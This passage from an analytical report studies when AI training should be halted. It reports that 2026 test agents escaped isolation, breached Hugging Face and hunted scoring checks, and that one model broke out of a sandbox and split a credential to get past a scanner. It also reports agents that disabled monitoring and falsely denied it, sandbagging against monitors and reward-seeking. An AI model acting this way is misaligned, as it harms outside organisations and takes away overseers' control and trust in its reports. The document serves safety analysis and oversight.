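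AI agents had taken over an internal server and kept it for more than a week before anyone noticed, which is a serious incident. OpenAI was right to stop the tests, but it restarted them with too little information. The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what it meant that the agents were communicating. They also did not know about the message board, even though another team had seen it in May and the on-call responders had identified it on June 27.

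Together, these observations showed that agents had been getting around their isolation since May, on ordinary tasks as well as hacking tests, and passing on what they learned. Someone who knew all this on July 6 would have had good evidence for each of the three claims. The agents could take over a server, they had already reached the internet, and the tests were due to restart the next day. That person could only have guessed how much harm might follow, but it would have been clear that repairing one flaw was not enough, because the agents were likely to look for another. The agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8, within about a day of the restart.

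### Ten days without the right evidence in the right hands

METR found that an agent that could not solve its ExploitGym task started a new message board that evening. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the research model. On July 10 one of them found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed online. On July 11 agents ran their own commands on the company's production servers, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several of its computer clusters. They ran code on 41 servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13.

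Three days later, Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not whose. The next day, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer, asking whether its data was safe. By then the evidence went beyond an indication of imminent harm, because the harm had already happened. But Hugging Face, which had the evidence, could not stop OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI did not know that its tests were the cause.

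OpenAI's own alert reached staff at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when agents were again breaking into its internal systems. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found during its investigation. Hugging Face had already canceled two of them in response to the intrusion into its own systems, and the companies realized they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI made its role public on July 21.

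In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to get solutions to the test. METR later found that this was not the main motive. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had a general way to produce ExploitGym's answers within four hours. They had read the paper describing the test, so they expected a second check on whether they had found each answer honestly. Most of the attack was aimed at learning how the scoring worked so that they could get past this check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the agents gained nothing. OpenAI's first explanation was plausible but incomplete. If the company had only put the solutions out of reach before restarting the tests, the agents would still have had a reason to attack.

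OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The accompanying blog post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), changes "could" to "should". "Should" fits late June and early July better than May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company over the incident, and that other states have asked it to preserve documents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as calling close attention to agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring". Delangue's criticism doesn't depend on hindsight, because it concerns what OpenAI was set up to notice. Before the incident, OpenAI had automated monitors that read agents' reasoning for signs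 of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests.

### When an undeployed model can do imminent harm

The breach shows that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it. How soon it can do so depends mostly on what the developer has connected it to.

A model in pretraining takes no actions, so the immediate dangers at that stage are theft and any checkpoint that engineers have taken out of the run and given tools. Models can act during reinforcement learning with tools, as the May runs showed, and during tests and internal use. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. Agents that staff use for everyday work may not have to escape to do harm, because the company gives them access to its systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes another case, in which the company paused its staff's access to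 an unreleased model after the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not caught.

In July, the agents took about three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face, and then less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access. No ordinary hearing would have finished in either period. The intrusion was serious, but the harm was limited, with no reported injuries. Whether it would satisfy a legal test written for catastrophes depends on the statute.

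A rule to halt training after an unexpected jump in capability would probably have missed this danger. The research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to persist and to work with other agents. METR judged that the group of agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a lot of time. A test that scores each agent separately would not show what the group could do.

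A model can be stolen at any stage, including pretraining. OpenAI did not report that the agents had accessed any model's weights, but they read the stored secrets and created connections that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal research systems to the internet. One model's escape could therefore make it easier for an outsider to steal another. By July 23, after the breach, OpenAI believed that it had shut down all work with the research model's family and secured the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On July 29 it shut down one more checkpoint that it had missed, which suggests that even a developer that wants to stop a model can need more than a week to find every copy.

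### The argument that this was only a containment failure

There is a good argument that the breach is weak evidence about whether to halt training. OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards to measure the most its models could do, and the package server had flaws that nobody knew about. The test also encouraged cheating, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. After the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. If these conditions fully explain the breach, OpenAI needed better containment and monitoring, and the training could have continued.

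This explains what happened in July fairly well, but not what happened in May. The agents in the May runs were filling in spreadsheets and looking for protein data, yet they also searched for a way out, and the safeguards switched off for a hacking test had nothing to do with that. OpenAI's repair of the server in early July was in effect a containment fix, and the agents found new flaws almost at once.

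METR's findings about the agents' reasoning also count against explaining the breach purely as a containment failure. Agents often wrote that the attack was out of scope or unethical and joined it anyway, so recognizing the problem was not enough to reliably stop them. Some refused, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

The hundredfold reduction is the strongest evidence on the other side, and it is a good reason to use those safeguards wherever possible. But it comes from experiments run after the incident, on a kind of behavior OpenAI already knew to look for. Even a hundredth as many attackers may be too many when a developer runs agents on this scale. Roughly, 700 attackers would become seven, and a single agent found both the exposed Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers. Developers will also keep testing models with the safeguards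 off, because they have no other way to find out how dangerous a model would be without them.

Even a pure containment failure would be evidence of a way harm could happen. The July intrusions were a reason to stop the tests and cut the connections, and the rising rate of forbidden probing was a reason to stop the training that was rewarding it. OpenAI eventually did both, although a separate worry about its Astra model also contributed to the August training pause.

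### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) announced a new rule for stopping. Automated monitors now check agents' actions and, where available, their written reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something concerning. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams then have 30 minutes to "conclusively determine" that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

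OpenAI's wording requires a pause only for the highest-priority alerts, although some news reports, including Forlini's, describe the rule as applying to any concerning activity. The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has tools. For Astra, it also covers all other tool use. It does not cover pretraining.

The rule reverses the burden of proof. On June 27 the test kept running because nobody had made a convincing case for stopping it. Under the new rule, the clock starts once an automated monitor finds that a violation is likely, and the activity is then paused unless the violation can be conclusively ruled out. This is sensible when a mistaken pause wastes a few hours of computing and a mistaken decision to continue could let agents into another company's servers. OpenAI's announcement does not give the rate of false alerts,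 which will largely determine how much the rule disrupts work. The monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing as the activity it watches.

OpenAI says its present monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is encouraging, although the company was checking the monitors against an attack it had already studied in detail. The rule would also have shortened the response on July 19. If that day's alert had counted as highest priority, the pause would have been due at about 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets.

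Whether the rule would have changed the June 27 decision depends on what staff counted as a false alarm. The alert was accurate, and the responders knew what had caused it. If a false alarm means that no agent crossed a boundary, the rule would have required a pause, again assuming the alert ranked high enough. If staff may also dismiss an alert because they recognize the test behind it, they could have made the same decision within the half hour. The rule would have done little about the July 7 restart, because it does not specify what staff must show before work resumes. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules about who can approve a restart.

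The monitors also have to detect the behavior. In July the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, so the attack was easy to recognize in the records. But METR found that agents had faked command results in at least 7 percent of the records it examined. All of these appeared to be small trials intended to fool the automated scorer. Forlini cites research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its actual goals. The burden of proof shifts only after an alert, so if agents deceive the monitors, the run continues by default.

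## OpenAI's Astra: stopping because a model became too capable

OpenAI restricted work on Astra, a model still unreleased in the summer of 2026, because of how well it did in tests. Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and its experts' judgment.

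OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the levels. It covers abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has "High" hacking ability, the level OpenAI had assigned to GPT-5.6 Sol, if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if, with no person helping, it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (working attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) against many important systems that are in real use and hardened with extra defenses. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

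For a High model, OpenAI mainly promises safeguards before release, plus security during development. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The company also promised to "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

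"Cannot rule out" is a low bar because OpenAI did not have to believe that Astra was Critical, only that the tests had failed to show otherwise. Doubt therefore counted in favor of caution. On September 1, after more testing, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the most direct evidence, which came from long trials against real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents, and the experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In a separate trial, it went from an ordinary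 user account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security company, got a more mixed result. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its browser challenge had one of the main defenses switched off.

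The two sets of results may differ because the targets, time limits and tools differed. Together they are strong evidence that Astra could break some well-defended software. Whether it could break "many" such systems, as OpenAI's definition requires, is more a matter of judgment, since the company described only two such successes in detail. That was still enough evidence to slow down, because a developer that waits until a model has broken into a long list of hardened systems will have had a Critical model for some time.

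### What OpenAI stopped, and what it restarted

OpenAI announced the full set of restrictions on August 18. It had imposed the first one immediately after the Hugging Face attack, when it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running in any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let jobs resume one at a time. The later restrictions overlapped, and the company didn't publish a start date for the two-week pause.

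| Work | What OpenAI did | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Paused | After two weeks |
| The largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | Held | August 28 |
| Astra and hacking-related research that fell short of the new security standard | Paused | Job by job, as each met the standard |
| Smaller experimental training runs | Held back some | Some were still on hold on September 1 |
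| Other small-scale training, tests and customer products | Continued | Not applicable |

The Astra finding was at most part of the reason for OpenAI's two-week pause. In August the company cited both the Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down, but in September it linked the pause to the attack and said the purpose had been to harden its training systems. Forlini quotes OpenAI telling reporters that its measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that remark was about the new safeguards, not the pause. The finding more clearly explains the restrictions on Astra research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant number of the affected jobs were still paused on August 18.

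Before restarting the largest run, OpenAI wanted to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. It also required stronger isolation for any job running code written by a model, and network controls that would still work if an agent took over one machine. OpenAI resumed the run once the new requirements were in place. It did not publish a score or failure rate that the run had to meet, so outsiders cannot check how demanding the conditions were.

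OpenAI estimated that the monitoring behind its 30-minute rule added about 20 percent to the computing used for inference, which in reinforcement learning means the model's attempts at its tasks. That percentage doesn't count the computing that updates the weights. If a run uses 70 percent of its computing for attempts, monitoring all of them would add about 14 percent to the total.

A halt over capability ends differently from a halt over an incident, because there may be nothing to repair. Astra was at least as able to hack on August 28 as on August 7. OpenAI argued that it could go ahead, and release the model on September 3, because Astra was better behaved and had better safeguards. In one test modeled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards targeted the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of trials, while Astra never did. But six days after the release,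 OpenAI added a warning to its system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

### How to recognize a jump

A high score counts as a jump only if it is well above the developer's forecast. To detect a jump, testers run the same tests in the same way on successive checkpoints, use the earlier scores to predict the next one, and compare the result with the prediction. They also need to know how much the score could vary by chance.

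OpenAI's framework only partly requires this. The company tests every covered model before release, using automated tests with a preset warning score, and can follow up with longer expert studies. It tests a checkpoint during development if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could already pose a severe risk. OpenAI did not say in its August 7 announcement what scores it had expected from Astra. Outsiders therefore know that Astra was far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not whether this surprised its developers.

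Chance alone cannot explain the gap that Irregular found. The two models solved 15 and 38 percent of the challenges, a difference of 23 percentage points. If the 226 challenges are treated as a random sample, the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench is less precise because it has only 22 challenges, in which a model attacks software similar to what the company uses to confine its models. GPT-5.6 Sol beat one challenge and Astra beat 10, a score of 45 percent with a margin of error of about 21 points either way. Astra's result is still worrying because escaping confinement would give a capable model a way to cause harm. OpenAI says it surrounds its confinement software with further layers of containment.

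A score can also rise because the testers changed how they ran the test. A model with a 30 percent chance of solving a task will solve it 76 percent of the time if it gets four independent attempts. Better instructions, more time or helper agents can have a similar effect. Testers can check for this by giving the older model the same advantages and seeing how much of the gap remains. If most of it disappears, the latest training did not cause most of the rise. The danger may still be real, since someone who stole the model could use the same tools, but halting the run would do little about it.

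Leaked answers are another problem. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspects the score is inflated because many of the flaws are old enough to have been in the training data. In one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one from 2024 that it had memorized. OpenAI then built a version of the test with 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The test software can leak answers too. In a biology test where the model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, some Astra checkpoints inferred that only one answer was correct because a label in the software contained "single_true".

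All of these problems make a model look more capable than it is, but deliberate underperformance makes it look less capable. If a later checkpoint stopped underperforming, its capabilities would seem to have jumped. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on tests without getting caught, Astra succeeded even against monitors built to detect this. The result shows that Astra could hide an ability, but not that it did so unprompted. A low score from a model like this is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should either find a method that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

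### All-or-nothing scores and "emergent abilities"

Some apparent jumps come from how a test is scored. Suppose an attack has six steps, the model must get all of them right, and success at one step does not affect the others. A model that succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time will complete the attack 26 percent of the time. If its success rate per step rises to 95 percent, it will complete the attack 74 percent of the time, so a modest improvement in the underlying skill almost triples the score.

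Researchers had argued about this effect for years. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks, such as arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and larger models suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them from the smaller models' results.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the suddenness came from the choice of score. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the apparent cases involved one of two scores that gave no credit for a near miss. When they regraded arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by how close each was to the correct one, the scores rose steadily instead of jumping.

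The criticism is right about prediction but less reassuring about danger. An incomplete exploit does not get an attacker into a computer, so an all-or-nothing score may be the better measure of when harm becomes possible. Developers need both kinds of score. ExploitBench gives credit for 16 stages on the way to a full attack, which should show progress early. ExploitGym, the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, gives credit only for a complete exploit. If the ExploitBench score climbs for several checkpoints while the ExploitGym score stays near zero, that is a warning that the model may soon be able to complete exploits.

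### How well can developers forecast?

Forecasting had improved by 2025, at least for broad trends. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted that the best AI agents would solve 87 percent of a standard set of programming tasks by the start of 2026. The best published score at that point was about 81 percent. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and found that the length of task models could complete with a 50 percent success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

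Trends like these are less useful for judging a single model. In November 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about 4 hours and 49 minutes, but the uncertainty ranged from under 2 hours to more than 20. A model twice as capable could easily have fallen within that range. METR also revised the trend itself in January 2026, when it added more long tasks and shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from about five and a half months to a little over four.

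Dangerous skills can improve faster than the general trend. OpenAI's models scored 27 percent on one set of hacking exercises in August 2025 and 76 percent that November. The company responded by planning as though each new model might be High. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High, and six months later it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

### What a rise on ARC-AGI-3 says about danger

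ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn to play unfamiliar games without instructions. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every game and that frontier models scored below 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra over its alignment test results.

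The two November scores came from the same model, so the 30-point difference between them came from the setup. Comparing the 100 percent score with the March score would mix that effect with the model's improvement. On the standard setup, the score still rose by about 70 points, which is much too large to be noise. But that rise took eight months and several models, so we can't tell from it whether any one training run had a sudden jump between checkpoints.

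The rise also doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Learning an unfamiliar game quickly is a general skill that would probably help a hacker, but the games have no security to break and aren't connected to any way of hurting people. A model can improve greatly in general without improving in a particular dangerous area. In OpenAI's announcement of the original GPT-6 Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called it a "meaningful step change" in handling new environments. Yet the model did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol at predicting which versions of a virus shell would assemble properly (0.528 against 0.529) or which bat coronaviruses would enter which animals' cells (0.42 against 0.43).

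A surprising result on ARC-AGI-3 is a good reason to rerun the hacking and biology tests that day, and perhaps to pause the run for the few hours they take, but it is not a good reason to halt the run for a month.

### Thresholds that take effect too late

A model reaches the Critical threshold only once it has the dangerous ability, so a halt triggered by that threshold comes after the danger exists. OpenAI was already using Astra internally when it announced that it could not rule out Critical ability, and some of that use did not meet the security standard it then adopted. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, also took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A model below the Critical threshold can evidently escape, although the harm in this case was far smaller than the catastrophes the framework is meant to prevent.

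The wording of the halt clause is a second weakness. OpenAI promised to halt until it had "specified" safeguards, which it could do by writing a document. Another part of the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so a document alone should not be enough to continue. But the framework sets no standard for how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls that version clearly better than the first but says that, without such a standard, it "isn't much of a commitment".

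OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it was still rewriting the document on August 18, according to Axios. The company therefore had to work out what a Critical model required when it might already have one, and while the delay was costing it money.

OpenAI did more than the clause required. It began restricting work on August 7, when it had only a result it could not rule out. It announced the formal finding on September 1, four days after restarting its largest run, so the promise to halt at Critical hardly applied. The public learned of the decision because OpenAI chose to announce it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company had also informed the administration voluntarily. A company under more pressure from a rival could have kept training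 and testing until it was certain.

An early-warning threshold would take effect at a lower level of ability, while the developer still has time to prepare. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version from 2023, argues that thresholds should allow for other people getting more out of a model than its developer can demonstrate. For a rough estimate of the margin, suppose a model would be dangerous without better safeguards once it could solve 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks. Its score is rising by 5 points a week, the safeguards take four weeks to build, and the developer tests every two weeks. Better tools might add 10 points. The developer should act when the score reaches 20 percent, which leaves 20 points for building the safeguards, 10 for the gap between tests and 10 for the tools.

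An early threshold will cause false alarms, since many models that reach 20 percent will never become dangerous, and more frequent testing will add to them. To avoid a long halt after every warning, the first threshold can require less disruptive steps, such as encrypting the checkpoints, restricting who can use them and testing every few days. The developer would then halt the run if the score approached the dangerous level before the safeguards were ready. OpenAI's High level already works partly this way, but it is far below Critical, and the company's models went from one to the other in about six months.

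## Signs of misalignment in OpenAI's internal models

A misaligned model pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. Misalignment shows up in what a model does unprompted, whereas a capability test measures what it can do when asked. It bears mostly on the route claim, because a capable model that works around its own restrictions can cause harm without a thief or criminal directing it. In 2026, besides slowing its training in August, OpenAI responded to signs of misalignment in its internal models in at least three other ways. It paused staff access to one model, canceled the release of another, and began strengthening its monitoring after agents had weakened it. Neither OpenAI nor the press described any of these three responses as an emergency halt of a training run.

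### The model that kept trying

The model that OpenAI took away from its staff could work alone for very long periods. In May it had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Some employees were using it under monitoring when it began to show behaviors that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI described two of these behaviors on July 20.

In one incident, an internal OpenAI model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told the OpenAI model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have blocked the upload. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked, but this one spent about an hour looking for a flaw in the sandbox, found one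 and posted its work. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later records used its method.

In the other case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that scored its answers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access credential in the model's code. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

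OpenAI attributed the behavior to the model's persistence, which also made it good at hard problems. OpenAI had also found that its models retained instructions less reliably over long sessions. This accounts for some of what happened, because two sets of instructions conflicted over where to post the results, and a model that had lost track of its instructions might follow the wrong set. But neither set told the model to break out of its sandbox, and forgetting doesn't explain why the model evaded a scanner, since it described how it was doing so.

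OpenAI paused internal use, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to keep track of its instructions. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can suspend it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model tried, without a good reason, to log into other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, which failed only because it timed out.

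OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks without a serious circumvention. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), praised the company for taking the model offline but warned against patching one problem after another. The warning is fair, because tests built from past incidents mainly show that a model no longer repeats those incidents.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as an improvement on GPT-6 Astra that needed less human help, but it canceled the release in late September. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of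 whether it stayed within what the user had authorized and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that it ignored instructions and tried to deceive researchers. All three articles draw on a single *Wall Street Journal* report, so their agreement adds little evidence.

The mildest reading is that GPT-6.1 Astra was a normal model with an unusually good predecessor. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. A successor could therefore be worse than GPT-6 Astra but no worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers had used all summer. That would not excuse deception, but it would make the result look less like a sudden danger.

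OpenAI stopped a product launch. Davis (2026), summarizing the *Journal*'s report, says the company would investigate the failures and keep using the same base model for research. That may mean OpenAI suspected the later stages of training more than pretraining. The decision also needed much less evidence than halting a training run would, because a developer can refuse to release a model that fails to meet a standard without showing that anyone is in danger.

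### The October monitoring cases

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes OpenAI's October 20 disclosure that two agents doing routine coding work had weakened the systems that watch for misalignment. On October 3, an agent making a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team because a user had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the Slack history. On October 6, OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed a program's connection to the monitor while moving the program to a new system, so that the result would match a reference version. The agent then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

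Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards before weakening them, so they had not overlooked them. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning too much determination to finish the job, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) also reports that the cause is unknown. OpenAI did not rate the incidents among its most severe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI said it was making monitoring harder to disable and developing tests of whether its models tend to evade it, but announced no pause.

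Losing an alert is more serious than the small size of these tasks suggests, because an agent that removes a monitor, even by mistake, also removes the alerts that would trigger OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

### Why one bad act proves little

An agent that deletes a monitor because the monitor is blocking its task leaves the same record as one that deletes it to avoid being watched. The record therefore supports both explanations, and how much it should change anyone's view depends on how likely each explanation was beforehand.

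Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of having a stable unwanted goal, and a model with such a goal is ten times as likely as an ordinary model to remove a monitor during a routine task. After one removal, the chance that the model has such a goal rises to about 9 percent. A second removal would raise it to about 50 percent, but only if the two removals were independent. They may not be, because copies of one model usually share the same weaknesses, and a badly worded instruction could mislead all of them.

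A developer that searches enough records will find something that looks sinister, so it needs to know how many it searched before judging how strong the evidence is. For example, a fault that appears once in 10,000 tasks would turn up about five times in the 54,000 tasks that OpenAI replayed.

### Four explanations and how to separate them

Reward hacking, over-persistence, confusion about instructions and a stable unwanted goal could each produce the behavior OpenAI saw. These causes should lead to different behavior when researchers change the situation and run the model again.

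| Explanation | What it predicts | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The model misbehaves where doing so would raise its score, often with tricks that earned reward in training | Change the scoring so that the trick earns nothing, and tell the model |
| Over-persistence | The model misbehaves when something blocks the task | Remove the obstacle, or give the model an easy way to report failure |
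| Confused instruction | The behavior changes with the wording | Repeat the task with a clear prohibition |
| Stable unwanted goal | The model works toward the same end in unrelated tasks, even at a cost to its score | Offer the same opportunity in many different tasks, with and without apparent monitoring |

These explanations can overlap. For example, training may reward persistence, and a persistent model may interpret an ambiguous instruction in whichever way lets it continue. The tests still help because each explanation has a different remedy. Clearer instructions would fix confusion, and a better scoring system might fix reward hacking. A stable unwanted goal is the strongest reason of the four to stop training, since a more capable model would pursue that goal more effectively.

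The October 3 case looks most like confusion about an instruction, because the agent cited a real instruction but applied it too broadly. The migration case fits over-persistence until the agent denied what it had done. By then it had nothing left to finish, although the denial would have made the work look complete to anyone checking it.

OpenAI could investigate the migration case by restoring the starting point and running the task a few hundred times. In half of the runs, engineers would replace the monitor with an unimportant component that was also missing from the reference version. If the agent removed the monitor and the component equally often, it was probably just matching the reference. If it removed the monitor much more often, the monitor was probably the target. The same runs would show whether the agent also lies about deleting unimportant components, which would suggest that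 its reports are generally unreliable. The experiment might take hours, so it could fit within a short pause.

Even good behavior can have more than one cause. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn reward and acts accordingly. An early game-playing program that drove a boat in circles to collect points was reward hacking, but it had no concept of reward. Conversely, a model might decide against cheating on a coding test only because it expects the grader to notice. That model is seeking reward without hacking it, and it would not cheat until it encountered a grader it could fool.

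### Measuring reward-seeking across checkpoints

A model that optimizes for its grader's approval behaves the same as one that optimizes for what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, studied checkpoints saved during an o3 reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

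Researchers made two copies of a checkpoint and gave them opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the automated grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. None of the documents showed a model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task.

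| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the odds that the early checkpoint would break a promise, and multiplied them by almost 70 for the late one. The late checkpoint had broken promises about as often before it read the documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. It mostly kept its promises when it thought the grader wanted that, whatever it believed the company's leadership wanted. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

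Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, at four points in the run. The grader's influence grew as training went on, clearly on two of the four main sets of tasks but with mixed results on the other two. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the company's leadership, the results changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that the later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents.

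Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. The original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the average shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the version trained to cheat.

The evidence of change over time comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result with a new model is hard to interpret, because the model may not have absorbed the invented documents. For now, the two studies support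 the claim that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking, but not that it always does.

A trend like this would be more useful than a single bad act in deciding whether to halt a run, because it would come from hundreds of trials and would link the problem to the training that a halt would stop. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise during a run could be an early warning that the grader is rewarding something the developers did not intend, but they say researchers still need to test whether it works as a warning.

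### Why training might spread such traits

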